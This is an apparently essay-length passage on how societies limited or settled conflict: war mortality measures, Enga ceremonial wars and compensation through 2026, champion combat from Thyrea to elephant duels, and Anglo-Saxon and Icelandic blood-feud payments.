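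A spectator at a Dani battle and a demographer could both be right about how deadly war was, because they measure different things. The spectator counts deaths in a single battle, while the demographer divides all war deaths in a year, including those in raids, by the whole population. A third measure is the share of all deaths that war causes, which reflects the risk accumulated over a lifetime. Suppose a community of 500 people, half of them male, loses an average of 2.5 men a year in skirmishes and ambushes. The annual death rate is 0.5 percent, roughly the average that Keeley reported for societies without states. The rate among males is 1 percent, and over 30 years about a quarter of them would die in war, even though a visitor could watch several battles without seeing anyone killed.

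According to Keeley's figures, war caused about 29 percent of men's deaths among the Dugum Dani and about 35 percent among the Mae Enga, a people of the Papua New Guinea highlands. Such numbers usually come from family histories in a few communities. Anthropologists were drawn to some of these communities because the people there fought, while colonial governments had already suppressed war in others.

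Comparing the proportion of people killed in small and large societies can also mislead, because a raid can kill a tenth of a hamlet in a morning, while no army can do that to a nation of 50 million. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) reviews two studies that accounted for population size, neither of which found that small-scale societies were inherently more lethal. Basava then compared who was at risk of being killed as an enemy in 73 societies, and found little or no link between indiscriminate killing and a society's size, levels of government or centralization. These findings undermine the idea that restraint in war arrived with the state, though they don't show that wars between small societies were mild.

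In *The evolution of peace*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki argues that two communities may both gain from peace and still fail to keep it, because a few young men can profit from a raid and leave everyone else to face the retaliation. Peace requires benefits that people would lose by fighting, and leaders or customs strong enough to restrain the raiders on their own side. He thinks these conditions emerged only within the last 100,000 years, and that people still fought intermittently afterward. However, a community organized well enough to keep a peace can also organize a larger war.

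### The Great Ceremonial Wars of the Enga

The Enga, who number about half a million, offer the best record of people building such restraints, losing them and partly rebuilding them. Polly Wiessner and Akii Tumu began collecting the oral histories of about 110 Enga tribes in 1985, and Nitze Pupu later joined them. Their book, *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (2024), begins with the arrival of the sweet potato about 350 to 400 years ago. The crop could feed large herds of pigs, and people fought over the best land to grow it on.

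The Great Ceremonial Wars, in which four pairs of tribes met in tournaments every eight to twenty years, grew out of those wars. The warriors on each side lodged with neutral clans, which fed them for weeks or months and also supplied fighters. By day, hundreds of men in full ceremonial dress fought in an agreed area while women sang and danced on the sidelines. At night, the men courted women from the host clans.

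Several rules kept the killing down:

- No land changed hands.
- Nobody could carry out ambushes or raids.
- Nobody could kill the *watenge*, the leaders who organized the war and the exchanges after it. An enemy could briefly capture one and pluck the plumes from his headdress.
- Relatives did not avenge the dead.

Four or five men died in each of the later episodes. Leaders on both sides eventually agreed to stop, and the warriors threw their weapons into the river. For the next two to four years, the tribes that had fought compensated the hosts for food, shelter and lost men. After the last Great War, more than twenty clans killed between 1,000 and 2,000 pigs in a single day. Opponents were forbidden to exchange anything with each other, so neither side could collect a prize from the other.

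The Great Wars did not decide who owned anything, which largely removed the problem of making a loser comply. A tribe that broke the rules would have gained no land by winning, and it would have endangered its standing with hosts and allies, which was where the profit lay. For the same reason, the Great Wars are limited evidence about settling disputes. They displayed strength, reset the balance between rivals and built trading ties. All the clans within a participating tribe also had to end their ordinary wars with one another before a Great War could start.

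Here the ritual came after the killing, whereas in a Maring war the restrained fight came first. At least two of the four rivalries grew out of wars in which one side had driven the other off its land. Wiessner and colleagues assume that the early episodes were less orderly than the later ones, but the oral record is too sparse to trace the change. Their witnesses were also old men remembering the most exciting months of their youth. No one knows how many deaths the tournaments prevented.

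The tournaments caused few deaths but were still a heavy burden, because each household had to raise the pigs and plant the extra gardens itself. Farther east, clans had developed the Tee, a cycle of ceremonial exchange in which a man could get pigs on credit from partners several links away. Tribes that saw how much wealth moved through the Tee realized they could hold the exchanges without the war. They gave up the Great Wars one by one in favor of this less burdensome practice, and fought the last in the late 1930s or early 1940s.

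### Paying the enemy

In earlier generations, a clan fighting an ordinary war compensated its allies for men who died helping it but paid its enemies little or nothing, on the grounds that they had come to kill. The losers could move elsewhere. But by about the mid-1800s the land was filling up and clans that fought had to go on living beside each other, so they began to pay for enemy dead as well.

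The killer's clan first handed over steamed pork in public. The victim's clan then sent piglets, axes and salt in private, which obliged the killer's clan to give live pigs in return, a few more than it owed. The process took two years or longer. A clan that took revenge in the meantime would have lost the pigs it was waiting for, so the delay discouraged revenge. Clan leaders watched for anyone who had received too little, and might give one of their own best pigs to the man most likely to cause trouble.

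Because clans now had to pay for every enemy death, they also had a reason to limit the damage. Wiessner and colleagues trace several rules of war to this incentive. Fighters were not to harm women or children, burn women's houses, finish off the wounded or kill anyone on a third clan's land.

Clans did not always pay compensation for the enemies they killed. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt recorded enemy deaths in wars between about 1900 and 1955. Clans left 3 of 28 deaths uncompensated in wars within a tribe, and 16 of 36 in wars between tribes. Wiessner's later dating of these wars lowers the share for wars between tribes in the years before 1950. People paid more reliably when they had more to lose from a continued quarrel. The payments also did not settle who owned conquered land, and clans fought over the same ground again.

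### What guns changed

Australian administrators suppressed most fighting after the Second World War, but it returned shortly before Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. The Enga still used bows through the 1980s. Wiessner recalls taking lunch up a hill to watch a war, which was "almost like a football game."

In 1990 some young men began fighting with shotguns and M-16 rifles, which the Enga had until then rejected in war. Clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos," and ambushes replaced pitched battles. Local courts for tribal fighting had existed since 1982, but they could not stop this. One elder who tried to mediate told Wiessner that armed youths had answered, "Get out of here, old man." The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) reports about 500 wars and 4,816 deaths from 1991 to 2010, with the following averages.

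| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

Among the Enga, deadlier weapons at first made a deal harder to find, although in Fearon's model they should make it easier. The elders who could negotiate and collect pigs no longer controlled the fighters, and a hired gunman did not have to live with the aftermath. Compensation probably became harder as well, since a war with 19 deaths leaves about five times as many to compensate for as one with 3.7.

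The deaths over those 20 years were about 1 percent of the population, or 0.05 percent a year. That is a tenth of Keeley's average for societies without states, even though the Enga used automatic rifles. The comparison is rough, because the Enga figure covers a whole province, including clans that were at peace, while many of Keeley's figures come from small groups that were fighting intensely. It still shows that deaths per war can be a very misleading measure of the danger people live with.

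### The return of settlement

From about 2005 the wars became shorter and less deadly. In *Toward peace* (2012), Wiessner and Pupu examined 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions, and credited the change to elders who adapted older institutions at the public's request. Village magistrates, who were local leaders with little legal training, heard disputes outdoors and pressed both sides to agree on compensation, mostly in pigs. A later review, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, describes Wiessner's analysis of 333 customary cases, in which third parties acted mainly to restore relationships.

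The share of wars that killed more than 50 people fell from 9 percent in 1991–95 to 1 percent in 2006–10, while the share with one to five deaths rose from 23 to 74 percent. The number of wars still rose until about 2009, so for most of this period the intertribal courts seem to have stopped wars early but not prevented them. Of the cases that reached these courts, 98 percent ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. Only 10 percent of cases in the state's District Courts led to a fine or jail. The two percentages measure different kinds of success, because an order or agreement does not mean that compensation was paid.

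The courts cannot be the whole explanation, since they had been available during the worst years. Wiessner lists economic exhaustion first. People had lost their land and houses and could see that they were gaining nothing. The courts then gave them a familiar way to stop, and the churches supplied an ideology of peace. Wiessner and Pupu did not expect the recovery to last. They warned that discontented young men and disputes over natural resources could start another cycle, and that people in a growing society might refuse to pay for kinsmen they hardly knew.

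### Enga fighting in 2025 and 2026

Large-scale killing has returned to Papua New Guinea. RNZ's *At least 26 killed in massacre in PNG highlands* reported that gunmen killed 26 men in a February 2024 ambush, which local police thought might be the largest massacre in the highlands in recent history. That September, ABC News' *Days of tribal violence in Papua New Guinea leave more than 35 dead* reported a battle that police blamed on illegal miners.

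Between those two events, in July 2024, the warring sides in the Wapenamanda district signed peace accords at a hotel in the national capital. Fighting there resumed in August 2025. In *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025) attribute the relapse partly to neglect after the signing. Each side tests a new peace with small breaches, and the local mediators who could have responded lacked money even for transport and phone calls. The older payments, by contrast, had kept the two sides in contact for years after the last battle.

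The violence spread beyond Wapenamanda. ReliefWeb's August humanitarian update, *Papua New Guinea* (2025), lists five confirmed deaths in the Tsak Valley. In Maip-Mulitaka, attackers struck a funeral gathering, injured at least 12 people and burned up to four villages. The September update, also titled *Papua New Guinea* (2025), reports that a provincial peace committee opened talks there on September 23.

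On January 2, 2026, police raided two places in the Tsak Valley under anti-terrorism powers. Five people died, and Waide (2026) reports that police and residents gave sharply different accounts of how. That month, NBC PNG's *Two killed as tribal violence rekindles on Western Highlands-Enga border* (2026) described the killing of a married couple in breach of a police ceasefire. In June, after killings in Laiagam, *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course Following Killings* (Jimal, 2026) reported appeals to two communities to stay calm and leave the matter to the law.

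These incidents do not provide an annual total comparable with the earlier figures, but they show people breaking the old rules. ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026), an analysis of events from January 2025 to January 2026, describes a change from customary warfare to sustained, low-intensity war with professional fighters, modern firearms and systematic attacks on civilians. Devpolicy Blog's *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG* (2026) found violence up to 2024 concentrated near the Porgera gold mine, where people have long disputed land and royalties. That is close to what Wiessner and Pupu had feared.

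Kipongi and colleagues want to adapt the old system to the new conditions. They propose paid local monitors, jobs outside the province for hired gunmen, and sureties that business and political leaders would forfeit if they funded violence. They also suggest buying back guns. Earlier attempts in Enga failed, and Kipongi and colleagues argue that a new one would need better security so that people no longer felt they had to keep a weapon. In August 2026 Enga's governor, Peter Ipatas, backed a national gun amnesty (Dumavi 2026, *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province*).

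## Champion combat in ancient and medieval war

The Enga made their ceremonial battles safer with rules, but hundreds of men still fought in them. Champion combat reduces the number of fighters instead. Each army picks one man or a small group, and everyone else watches or goes home.

Many fights between champions came before a battle rather than replacing it. *The Duel in Medieval Western Mentality* follows Charles de Smedt, who wrote in 1894 that in a public duel two rulers, commanders or chosen champions fight for the victory of a nation or an army. The *mubarizun*, trained duelists in the Muslim armies of the seventh century, instead fought the enemy's champions before a battle, a custom that Byzantine and Persian armies shared. They had orders not to chase a beaten opponent more than two-thirds of the way to the enemy lines, and once the duels were over the whole army advanced. At Badr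 in 624, three of Muhammad's followers defeated three Meccans, and then the two armies fought. Such duels could raise one side's morale and lower the other's, but neither side had promised to leave if its champion lost.

### The Battle of the Champions

Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation) describes the most famous attempt to decide a war by champions. Sparta had seized Thyrea, a border plain that belonged to Argos, and in about 546 BC the Argive army marched out to save it. The two sides agreed that 300 men from each would fight and that the winners' city would get the land. The rest of both armies went home so that they could not step in if their side was losing.

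By nightfall only three of the 600 were alive: Alcenor and Chromios of Argos, and Othryades of Sparta. The two Argives thought they had won and ran home. Othryades stripped the Argive dead of their armor, carried it to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, the Argives claimed victory because more of their men had survived, and the Spartans claimed it because the Argives had left the field. The argument turned into a full battle, which Sparta won after many had died on both sides. Othryades, ashamed to have outlived his company, killed himself.

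The agreement had dealt with interference but not with how to decide the winner. In *The Battle of the Champions*, Brouwers quotes the historian Hans van Wees, who thinks the contest failed because the Greeks still had no agreed rules for this. An umpire might have helped. In a later version by Plutarch, a council of Greek states arranges the combat, inspects the field and rules for Sparta, and no second battle follows. But with two survivors against one, the result was too close to give either city reason to think its army was weaker.

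The contest also killed many men. Bayliss estimates in *The Battle of Champions* that the 597 dead were perhaps 5 percent of the male citizens of the two cities. Modern estimates cited by Bershadsky in *The Border of War and Peace* put losses in an ordinary battle between hoplites, the armored spearmen of Greek cities, at about 3 to 10 percent for the winners and 10 to 20 percent for the losers. At those rates, a battle between two armies of 3,000 men each would have killed between 390 and 900. The death toll from the champions' fight falls in the middle of that range, and the full battle that followed added to it.

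All this assumes that the story is true. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and Bershadsky suspects that Herodotus joined a legend to a real Spartan conquest. Herodotus says the Spartans began to wear their hair long to celebrate the victory, but artists had portrayed long-haired Spartans much earlier. A hoplite battle with only three survivors also fits myth better than military history.

Bershadsky's own theory is that, before the conquest, young men from the two cities met in ritual battles for the plain, and the winning city held it until the next battle. The evidence is circumstantial. At one Spartan festival, for instance, choruses honored the dead of Thyrea and their leaders wore "thyreatic" wreaths. If the theory is right, a city could bear to lose because it could win the plain back a few years later. The students who accepted lost coin flips in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment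 were in a similar position.

### The clause of 420 BC

Argos still claimed the land in 420 BC, when its thirty-year truce with Sparta had run out and it sent envoys to negotiate a new one. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, reports that the envoys first asked for another state or a private person to arbitrate the dispute. The Spartans, who held the land, refused to discuss it.

The envoys then proposed a fifty-year treaty under which either city could challenge the other to settle the question by battle, as they had done before, as long as neither was suffering from war or plague. The winners could not pursue the losers across the frontier of Argos or Sparta. The Spartans considered this "mere folly" at first, but they were anxious to have Argos as a friend, so they agreed and put the terms in writing.

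Thucydides mentions no limit on the number of fighters, although modern accounts often call this a rematch between 300 champions. The clause limited the stakes by forbidding pursuit, so a defeated city would lose the border land and some of its men but would not be invaded.

Sparta had little to gain from any contest over land it already occupied, but Argos may have expected to win. Argos had recently begun to train a thousand wealthy young men at public expense, and Bershadsky argues that the city's oligarchs, who wanted peace with Sparta, intended this force to fight the proposed battle. This explanation seems more plausible than historians' usual dismissal of the proposal as nostalgia, since a party will tend to propose a contest that suits it.

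Neither side ever used the clause. Before anyone swore the oaths the treaty still needed, the Athenian politician Alcibiades persuaded Argos to ally with Athens instead. Sparta defeated the Argives at Mantinea two years later. Argos got Thyrea back some two centuries after first losing it. The Greek travel writer Pausanias mentions an arbitration by Philip of Macedon. Philip had an army large enough to impose his decision, unlike the arbitrator Argos had asked for in 420.

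### Three brothers, twelve men, thirty men

The other well-known cases vary greatly in how far a historian can trust them.

| Combat | Source | What was at stake | Did the losers honor the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horatii and Curiatii, 7th century BC | Legend, in a history written about 600 years later | Whether Rome or Alba Longa would rule the other | At first, but Alba soon betrayed Rome |
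| Twelve against twelve at Gibeon, about 1000 BC | Later chronicle, in the Bible | Unstated | Nobody won, and a battle followed |
| Mstislav and Rededia, 1022 | Chronicle compiled about 90 years later | The loser's family, goods and land | Yes |
| Combat of the Thirty, 1351 | Near-contemporary chronicles and a poem | Honor and ransoms | Yes, but the war went on |
| Elephant duels, from the late 13th century | Inscriptions and royal annals | The war | The duel's winner also won the war |

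According to the Roman historian Livy, the commander of Alba Longa suggested a limited fight with Rome because a full battle would leave both cities too weak to resist the Etruscans. Three brothers from each city fought, after a Roman priest called on Jupiter to strike the Roman people if they were the first to break the agreement. Two of the Roman brothers, the Horatii, soon died. The third pretended to flee. His three wounded pursuers became separated as they chased him, and he killed them one at a time.

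Alba submitted, but its people came to resent having staked their state on three soldiers. Alba's leader secretly encouraged two other towns to attack Rome and held back his own troops during the battle. The Romans won anyway, tore him apart between two chariots and destroyed Alba. Livy admits that earlier writers disagreed about which set of brothers was Roman, so the details deserve little trust. He still thought it plausible that a people would obey such a result for a while and then look for a way to escape it.

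According to 2 Samuel, the commander Abner proposed to his rival Joab at Gibeon that some of their young men should "play" before them. Twelve men from each side fought. Each seized his opponent by the head and stabbed him in the side, and all of them fell together. The battle that followed killed 20 of David's men and 360 of Abner's. Abner may have wanted the contest to replace the battle or only to open it.

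The Combat of the Thirty is much better documented. The chronicler Jean Froissart met one of the survivors, whose face was still scarred. During a war over who should inherit the duchy of Brittany, the captains of two neighboring garrisons agreed to fight with thirty men each, and paused partway through for a drink. The side allied with France killed the opposing captain and several of his men, and the rest surrendered and paid ransoms. The captains had never offered to give up their castles or the duchy if they lost. The war continued until 1364, when the claimant whose men had won the combat was defeated.

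### Duels on elephants

Champion combat came closest to an established procedure in mainland Southeast Asia, where leaders duelled on war elephants. According to Terwiel's *What Happened at Nong Sarai* (2013), two armies could negotiate a duel between two men of equal rank if the armies were about equally strong and skirmishes had not shown which was likely to win. Each man rode with a driver in front and one or more bodyguards behind. Everyone else stopped fighting, and the duel decided the battle. In all the accounts Terwiel knows of from the late thirteenth century onward, the side that won the duel also won the war.

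That record is impressive, but victors wrote much of it. An army whose king has just died may also retreat because it has no leader, regardless of what it had agreed to.

The most celebrated of these duels, between Prince Naresuan of Siam and the Burmese crown prince at Nong Sarai in 1593, probably never took place. Thai schoolbooks say that Naresuan challenged the crown prince, killed him and freed Siam from Burmese rule. Terwiel compared ten accounts from Siamese, Burmese, European and Persian sources. In the oldest Siamese account, which a Dutch resident recorded in 1640, the princes' elephants charge each other and nobody issues a challenge. In the Burmese version and an early Jesuit letter, the crown prince dies of a gunshot. Even the standard version is inconsistent, because Naresuan's troops slaughter the retreating Burmese after he wins the duel, yet he then threatens to punish his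 officers for leaving him to fight alone.

Terwiel also asks why the Burmese would have agreed to a duel. They had brought a huge army to subdue a rebellious vassal and were fairly sure of winning. A duel would have risked that likely victory and conceded that Naresuan was the crown prince's equal, which was the point in dispute. A much stronger side also has reason to refuse a coin toss, which would replace its likely victory with even odds.

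The duel seems to have been added to the story later. Chutintaranond, in *The Image of the Burmese Enemy in Thai Perceptions and Historical Writings*, notes that a chronicle of 1680 does not glorify Naresuan's victory, but royal chronicles written almost two centuries afterward do. The legend still matters in Thailand, where an 84-year-old historian faced prosecution in a military court for doubting details of the fight, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Thailand Drops Charges Against Historian Who Questioned the Facts*.

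### What a champion's victory proves

A single duel reveals very little about two armies. In the earlier example of a war over a prize worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose this is the average of two equally likely cases, one where A's true chance is 80 percent and one where it is 40 percent. Suppose also that A's champion wins the duel 55 percent of the time in the first case and 45 percent in the second, since better armies tend to have slightly better champions.

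If A's champion wins, A's estimated chance of winning a war rises from 60 to 62 percent, and war is then worth 18 to B, down from 20 before the duel. If A's champion loses, war is worth 38 to A, down from 40. Either way, the loser is supposed to give up everything but has almost as much reason to fight as before the duel, so the compliance condition fails.

Larger teams reveal more because luck partly evens out, but a city can have 300 superb fighters and a poor army behind them. (A simulated war between AI systems could in principle model the whole of both armies.)

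When rulers fight each other, the result can change the war as well as predict it. In 1022 Mstislav, a Russian prince, killed Rededia, the prince of the Kasogs, in single combat. He took Rededia's wife and sons and made the Kasogs pay tribute. The Kasog army was less likely to win without its leader. A fight between two claimants to a throne can also remove the cause of the war, because the loser's supporters no longer have a candidate. Álvaro II of Kongo and his brother reportedly settled a succession this way in the late sixteenth century.

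Killing a leader in a duel can also tempt the winning side to attack. In the early sixteenth century, the emir Mahfuz of Adal offered to fight any Christian in the Ethiopian army, on the understanding that both armies would then withdraw. A soldier named Gabriel Andreas killed him and threw his head at the emperor's feet. The Ethiopians charged at once and raided Adal's territory. For a duel to replace a battle, the winners as well as the losers must be better off stopping, and the winners may not be if the duel has just thrown the enemy into confusion.

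### Oaths and gods

Champion combat could still have worked if something other than the odds punished the side that broke its word. Oaths are the obvious candidate, since people who swore them often believed a god would avenge a breach. In Livy's story, the oath may have helped secure Alba's submission, but it did not keep Alba loyal, and it was the Roman army that punished the breach. An oath also fails in the *Iliad*. The Greeks and Trojans swear to let a duel between Paris and Menelaus settle the war, but Paris vanishes when he is about to lose, and a Trojan archer breaks the truce.

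In medieval Europe, a side that wanted to escape an oath could also ask the Church to cancel it. In 1283 Peter of Aragon and Charles of Anjou agreed to fight for the crown of Sicily at Bordeaux, with a hundred knights each. Edward I of England, who ruled the region as Duke of Gascony, was to umpire. The pope deposed Peter and forbade Edward to preside. Philip III of France promised Charles sixty of his hundred knights and planned to bring thousands more men to Bordeaux. According to the popular historian Pilling (2019), in *Sliced and diced*, Philip and Charles intended to ambush and murder Peter, and a papal legate formally absolved Philip beforehand of any oath or obligation to Peter.

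Religion could also help, by persuading the losing champion's side that it would lose the war. In medieval Russia, people took the outcome of a champions' fight as a sign of which side heaven favored. An army that believed this would see one duel as better evidence of who would win the war than any number of skirmishes.

But both sides have to hold the belief and agree on what the sign was. The Argives and Spartans could not even agree on who had won. In the Bible, Goliath offers to make the Philistines the Israelites' servants if he loses. When David kills him, the Philistines run away instead of submitting, and the Israelites chase them and kill many. The Philistines seem to have taken his defeat as a very bad omen, but not to have felt bound by the terms he offered.

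### Honor and the challenges nobody fought

Dishonor was probably the strongest of these penalties when the stakes were small. The captives of 1351 kept their word because a knight who cheated on a ransom would be disgraced among people he had to live with, and because a ransom was a smaller loss than a duchy. At Thyrea, concern for honor did more harm than good. It kept Othryades at his post, drove him to suicide and gave both cities a reason not to concede. Medieval courts also let some litigants hire champions, but they could punish a loser who ignored the verdict.

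Honor also put more pressure on a ruler to accept a challenge than to obey the result, and rulers found ways to accept without fighting. Neither Peter nor Charles of Anjou could risk looking afraid in 1283, so both went to Bordeaux. Uwe Israel describes them as riding past each other in the title of a study cited in *Laissez-les aller* (Hiltmann and Israel, 2007). By the usual account, Peter came early and in disguise, had an official record his presence and left. Charles arrived later with his knights, and each man declared that the other had failed to appear. The affair's one practical effect was to help keep Charles away from the war in Italy.

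The emperor Charles V and Francis I of France made a similar show in the 1520s. Charles had captured Francis in battle in 1525 and released him after he swore to give up Burgundy. Francis broke the promise, although Charles held his two sons hostage in Spain. *Wars with France* recounts that in 1526 Charles angrily told the French ambassador that he and Francis should fight hand to hand to spare Christian blood. Francis had already broken an oath with his sons' freedom at stake, so he would hardly have surrendered a province because he lost a duel.

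By 1528 Charles and Francis were exchanging formal challenges. British History Online's *Venice*, a calendar of Venetian state papers, includes a notary's record of the day Charles's herald came to Paris. Francis received him on a throne, with the doors open to the public, in front of the pope's legate and the ambassadors of England, Scotland, Venice and Florence. He immediately demanded the "patent for the battle field," a document guaranteeing a safe place to fight. The herald had orders to deliver his message before handing anything over, but Francis repeatedly interrupted him and refused to hear any more.

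Francis then told his secretary to note that he had not failed and would not refuse to fight if he received the patent in due form. He had the ambassadors confirm that the record was accurate. The challenge gave him a record of his courage, witnessed by the governments whose opinion he cared about, without risk to his life or territory. Charles could blame Francis for silencing his herald. Neither learned anything about the other's army or willingness to fight a duel.

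The war ended the following year, when Francis's mother and Charles's aunt negotiated a peace at Cambrai. Francis kept Burgundy and bought back his sons for two million gold crowns.

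## Blood feud and payment in place of revenge

A blood feud is a series of revenge attacks between two groups, usually of kin, in which each side sees its latest killing as retaliation for the other's. One man's act puts his whole family in danger, whereas in champion combat a few men took on the danger for everyone else. Many societies let the killer's side pay compensation instead of facing revenge.

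### How a feud works

When a man kills someone from another family, the victim's relatives hold the killer's whole group liable and may kill him, his brother or his cousin. Miller (1983), in *Choosing the Avenger*, a study of feuds in medieval Iceland and England, gives several reasons why avengers passed over the actual killer. He might be dead, outlawed or too dangerous to approach. He might rank so far below his victim that his death would not make up for the loss. Some avengers also wanted to humiliate the other side by killing its best man. A Norwegian law introduced into Iceland around 1270 condemned this as barbaric.

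Group liability is unjust to a killer's relatives, but it gives them a strong reason to restrain him beforehand and to help pay compensation afterward. It also means that he can't end the matter by running away.

Both sides in a blood feud keep a rough count of deaths, wounds and insults and aim to get even, but they seldom agree on when they are. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, Miller finds a paradox in the Icelandic sagas, prose accounts of feuds mostly written down in the thirteenth century. A family could not get even without getting ahead, because a blow that restored its standing left the other family a blow behind.

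Revenge is a costly signal. It exposes the avenger to a counterattack, but it shows other people that his family is dangerous to rob or kill. A family that lets a death pass may soon suffer another. Once a family is known for taking revenge, it can often collect payment without killing anyone.

Marriage and friendship gave some people ties to both sides of a feud. The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued in 1955 that such people restrain feuds, since they lose whichever side wins. In *Choosing the Avenger*, Miller is less sure. One saga character, Styr, fought alongside his cousins against his own son-in-law, killed one of the son-in-law's men, then changed sides and killed one of his cousins' followers to balance the first killing. Miller thinks people knew that marriage alliances would prevent few killings, perhaps none, but kept arranging them because they made peace slightly more likely.

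### The price of a life

The Anglo-Saxons called the price of a person's life *wergild*, or "man-price." Æthelberht, king of Kent, issued the oldest surviving English list of such payments in about 600. Under *Æthelberht's "Code"*, as translated by Oliver (2002), anyone who killed an ordinary free man owed 100 shillings, with 20 due at the open grave and the full price due within 40 nights. The king took another 50 shillings. If the killer left the country, his kinsmen owed half the man-price.

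A Kentish shilling contained 20 sceattas. Hines (2010), in *Units of Account in Gold and Silver in Seventh-Century England*, makes a good case that a sceatt was worth the same as an early penny. A cow cost 20 pennies in the London price lists cited in *Aethelberht's Laws*, a set of seminar notes from the Ames Foundation, so a Kentish shilling was worth about one cow. Those prices date from three centuries after Æthelberht, so the conversion gives only a rough sense of scale. The amounts below come from the translation in the Kent Archaeological Society's *Æthelberht's Code, c.600 CE*.

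| Harm | Shillings, or roughly cows |
|---|---|
| Destroying a man's genitals | 300 |
| Killing an ordinary free man | 100 |
| Putting out an eye, or cutting off a foot | 50 |
| Cutting off a thumb | 20 |
| Cutting off an ear | 12 |
| Knocking out a front tooth | 6 |
| Punching someone on the nose | 3 |

The list runs down the body from the hair to the toenails. In an essay printed with Oliver's translation, the legal historian Brian Simpson explains that such detail was useful because two angry families who have to negotiate payment for a death may easily start fighting again, and a published price removes the need to negotiate. Simpson thinks Æthelberht's main innovation, probably under the influence of the Church, was to declare that a family could take money instead of revenge without doing wrong. He doubts that the king could have forced anyone to take it.

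It is also doubtful that many killers paid in full. According to the Ames Foundation's notes, 100 shillings would have bought 400 sheep, more than an ordinary free farmer or most groups of farming kin could pay. Simpson suggests that a killer might have paid less or become a debt slave to the victim's family.

Payment could even settle quarrels between kingdoms. The people of Kent killed Mul, a West Saxon prince, in 687. Seven years later King Wihtred of Kent paid the West Saxons for the death, and in return they made peace and recognized him as king. The chronicle records the payment as 300,000 but doesn't name the unit. Hines takes it to mean sceattas, which would make the payment worth about 15,000 cows, and finds that amount believable compared with what Continental kings paid for murdered royalty.

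Later English kings put more pressure on both families. Alfred, who compiled his laws in about 892, forbade a man who found his enemy at home to attack before demanding justice. He could besiege the house for seven nights. If the enemy then gave up his weapons, the besieger had to keep him unharmed for another thirty nights while word went to his kin, who could then find the money. A man too weak to mount a siege had to ask the local alderman for help, and then the king.

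In the 940s King Edmund tried to confine the feud to the killer. The killer had twelve months to buy it off with help from his friends. His relatives could escape it by disowning him, as long as they gave him neither food nor shelter. Anyone who then took revenge on them became the king's enemy and forfeited all he owned.

### An Icelandic settlement, step by step

Iceland had laws and courts from about 930, but until the 1260s it had no king and nobody whose job was to carry out a verdict. Free householders attached themselves to chieftains and could switch to another if theirs failed to protect them. Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, calls arbitration the most important method of settling disputes there. It usually went as follows:

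1. The injured householder took his claim to his chieftain, who took over the case whether or not it was a good one. A chieftain who refused would have alarmed all his other followers.
2. Mediators arranged a truce. They were often men with friends on both sides, who could not fight for one without betraying the other.
3. The parties shook hands on a promise to accept the award, and each usually named the same number of arbitrators. If two arbitrators disagreed, they could draw lots to decide which of them would give the ruling, or pass the case to a third.
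4. The arbitrators set each side's injuries against the other's and put a price on the difference. They could not impose outlawry or take away land or a chieftaincy unless both parties had agreed to this beforehand.
5. The losing side paid. After a serious dispute it might add gifts, and the former enemies sometimes became allies.

The ban on taking land or office limited how much a chieftain could lose in a settlement. The chieftain Þorgils wounded another chieftain, Hafliði, in a quarrel that ended in about 1120. Hafliði could set as large a fine as he liked, but he could not take Þorgils's estate or rank. According to the saga, one man remarked on how much Hafliði charged for an injury to one part of his body. Þorgils paid, and then gave Hafliði five horses, a gold ring and a cloak. The two took the same side in important cases for the rest of their lives.

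A person who refused to settle could be sued and outlawed. A lesser outlaw had to leave Iceland for three years. A full outlaw lost his property, nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him, and anybody could kill him without owing compensation. But the winner of the case had to enforce the sentence himself, which could be hard against a powerful opponent. In one saga quoted in *Choosing the Avenger*, someone tells a plaintiff who has won such a case that he has gained the right to call his opponent an outlaw.

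Sigurðsson describes what could happen when a fine went unpaid. In about 1157 a bishop fined the chieftain Einarr Þorgilsson for making an accusation that an ordeal had apparently disproved. Einarr, who had not paid, later learned that the accusation was true and that another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, had known this all along. Each man took the other to court, and the courts sentenced both to three years' exile. They responded by seizing each other's property, and Einarr looted and burned Sturla's farm. Further rulings failed to end the dispute. After Sturla won a battle in 1171, the two men finally accepted a ruling from the two most powerful chieftains in the country, and it held.

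### Selling a claim

When payment depends on the threat of revenge, offenders have little reason to pay a victim whose family cannot fight. The economist David Friedman argued in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) that Iceland addressed this problem by treating a claim for compensation as a kind of property, which a weak victim could sell or give to someone strong enough to collect.

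Suppose a killer would pay 80 cows to avoid a feud with a chieftain, but only 20 to avoid one with a poor widow's relatives. A chieftain could buy the widow's claim for 40 cows and collect 80 from the killer. The widow would get twice what her own family could have extracted, and the killer would save nothing by choosing a weak victim. A chieftain who wanted to look like a good protector might take on even a claim that brought in nothing.

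This ingenious account describes something Icelanders did, but the practice required several strong men to choose from, at least one of them willing to confront the killer. By the early thirteenth century a few families had taken control of most of the chieftaincies, and their wars ended only when Iceland submitted to the Norwegian king in 1262–64. Friedman calculated that even in those last violent decades, Icelanders killed one another at about the US murder rate of the 1970s. But his count rests on sagas about chieftains, and saga writers had little reason to record the deaths of farmhands.

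### Why money was hard to accept

In the sagas, men refuse good offers of compensation because they do not want to carry a dead kinsman in their purse. *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* explains this through honor, which a man could gain mainly at someone else's expense. Accepting payment could suggest that he was afraid to take revenge, or that his brother had been for sale. The same payment could also look like a victory if the other side had plainly given in. The size of the award, who set it and who had to ask for it could all matter as much as the cattle the family received.

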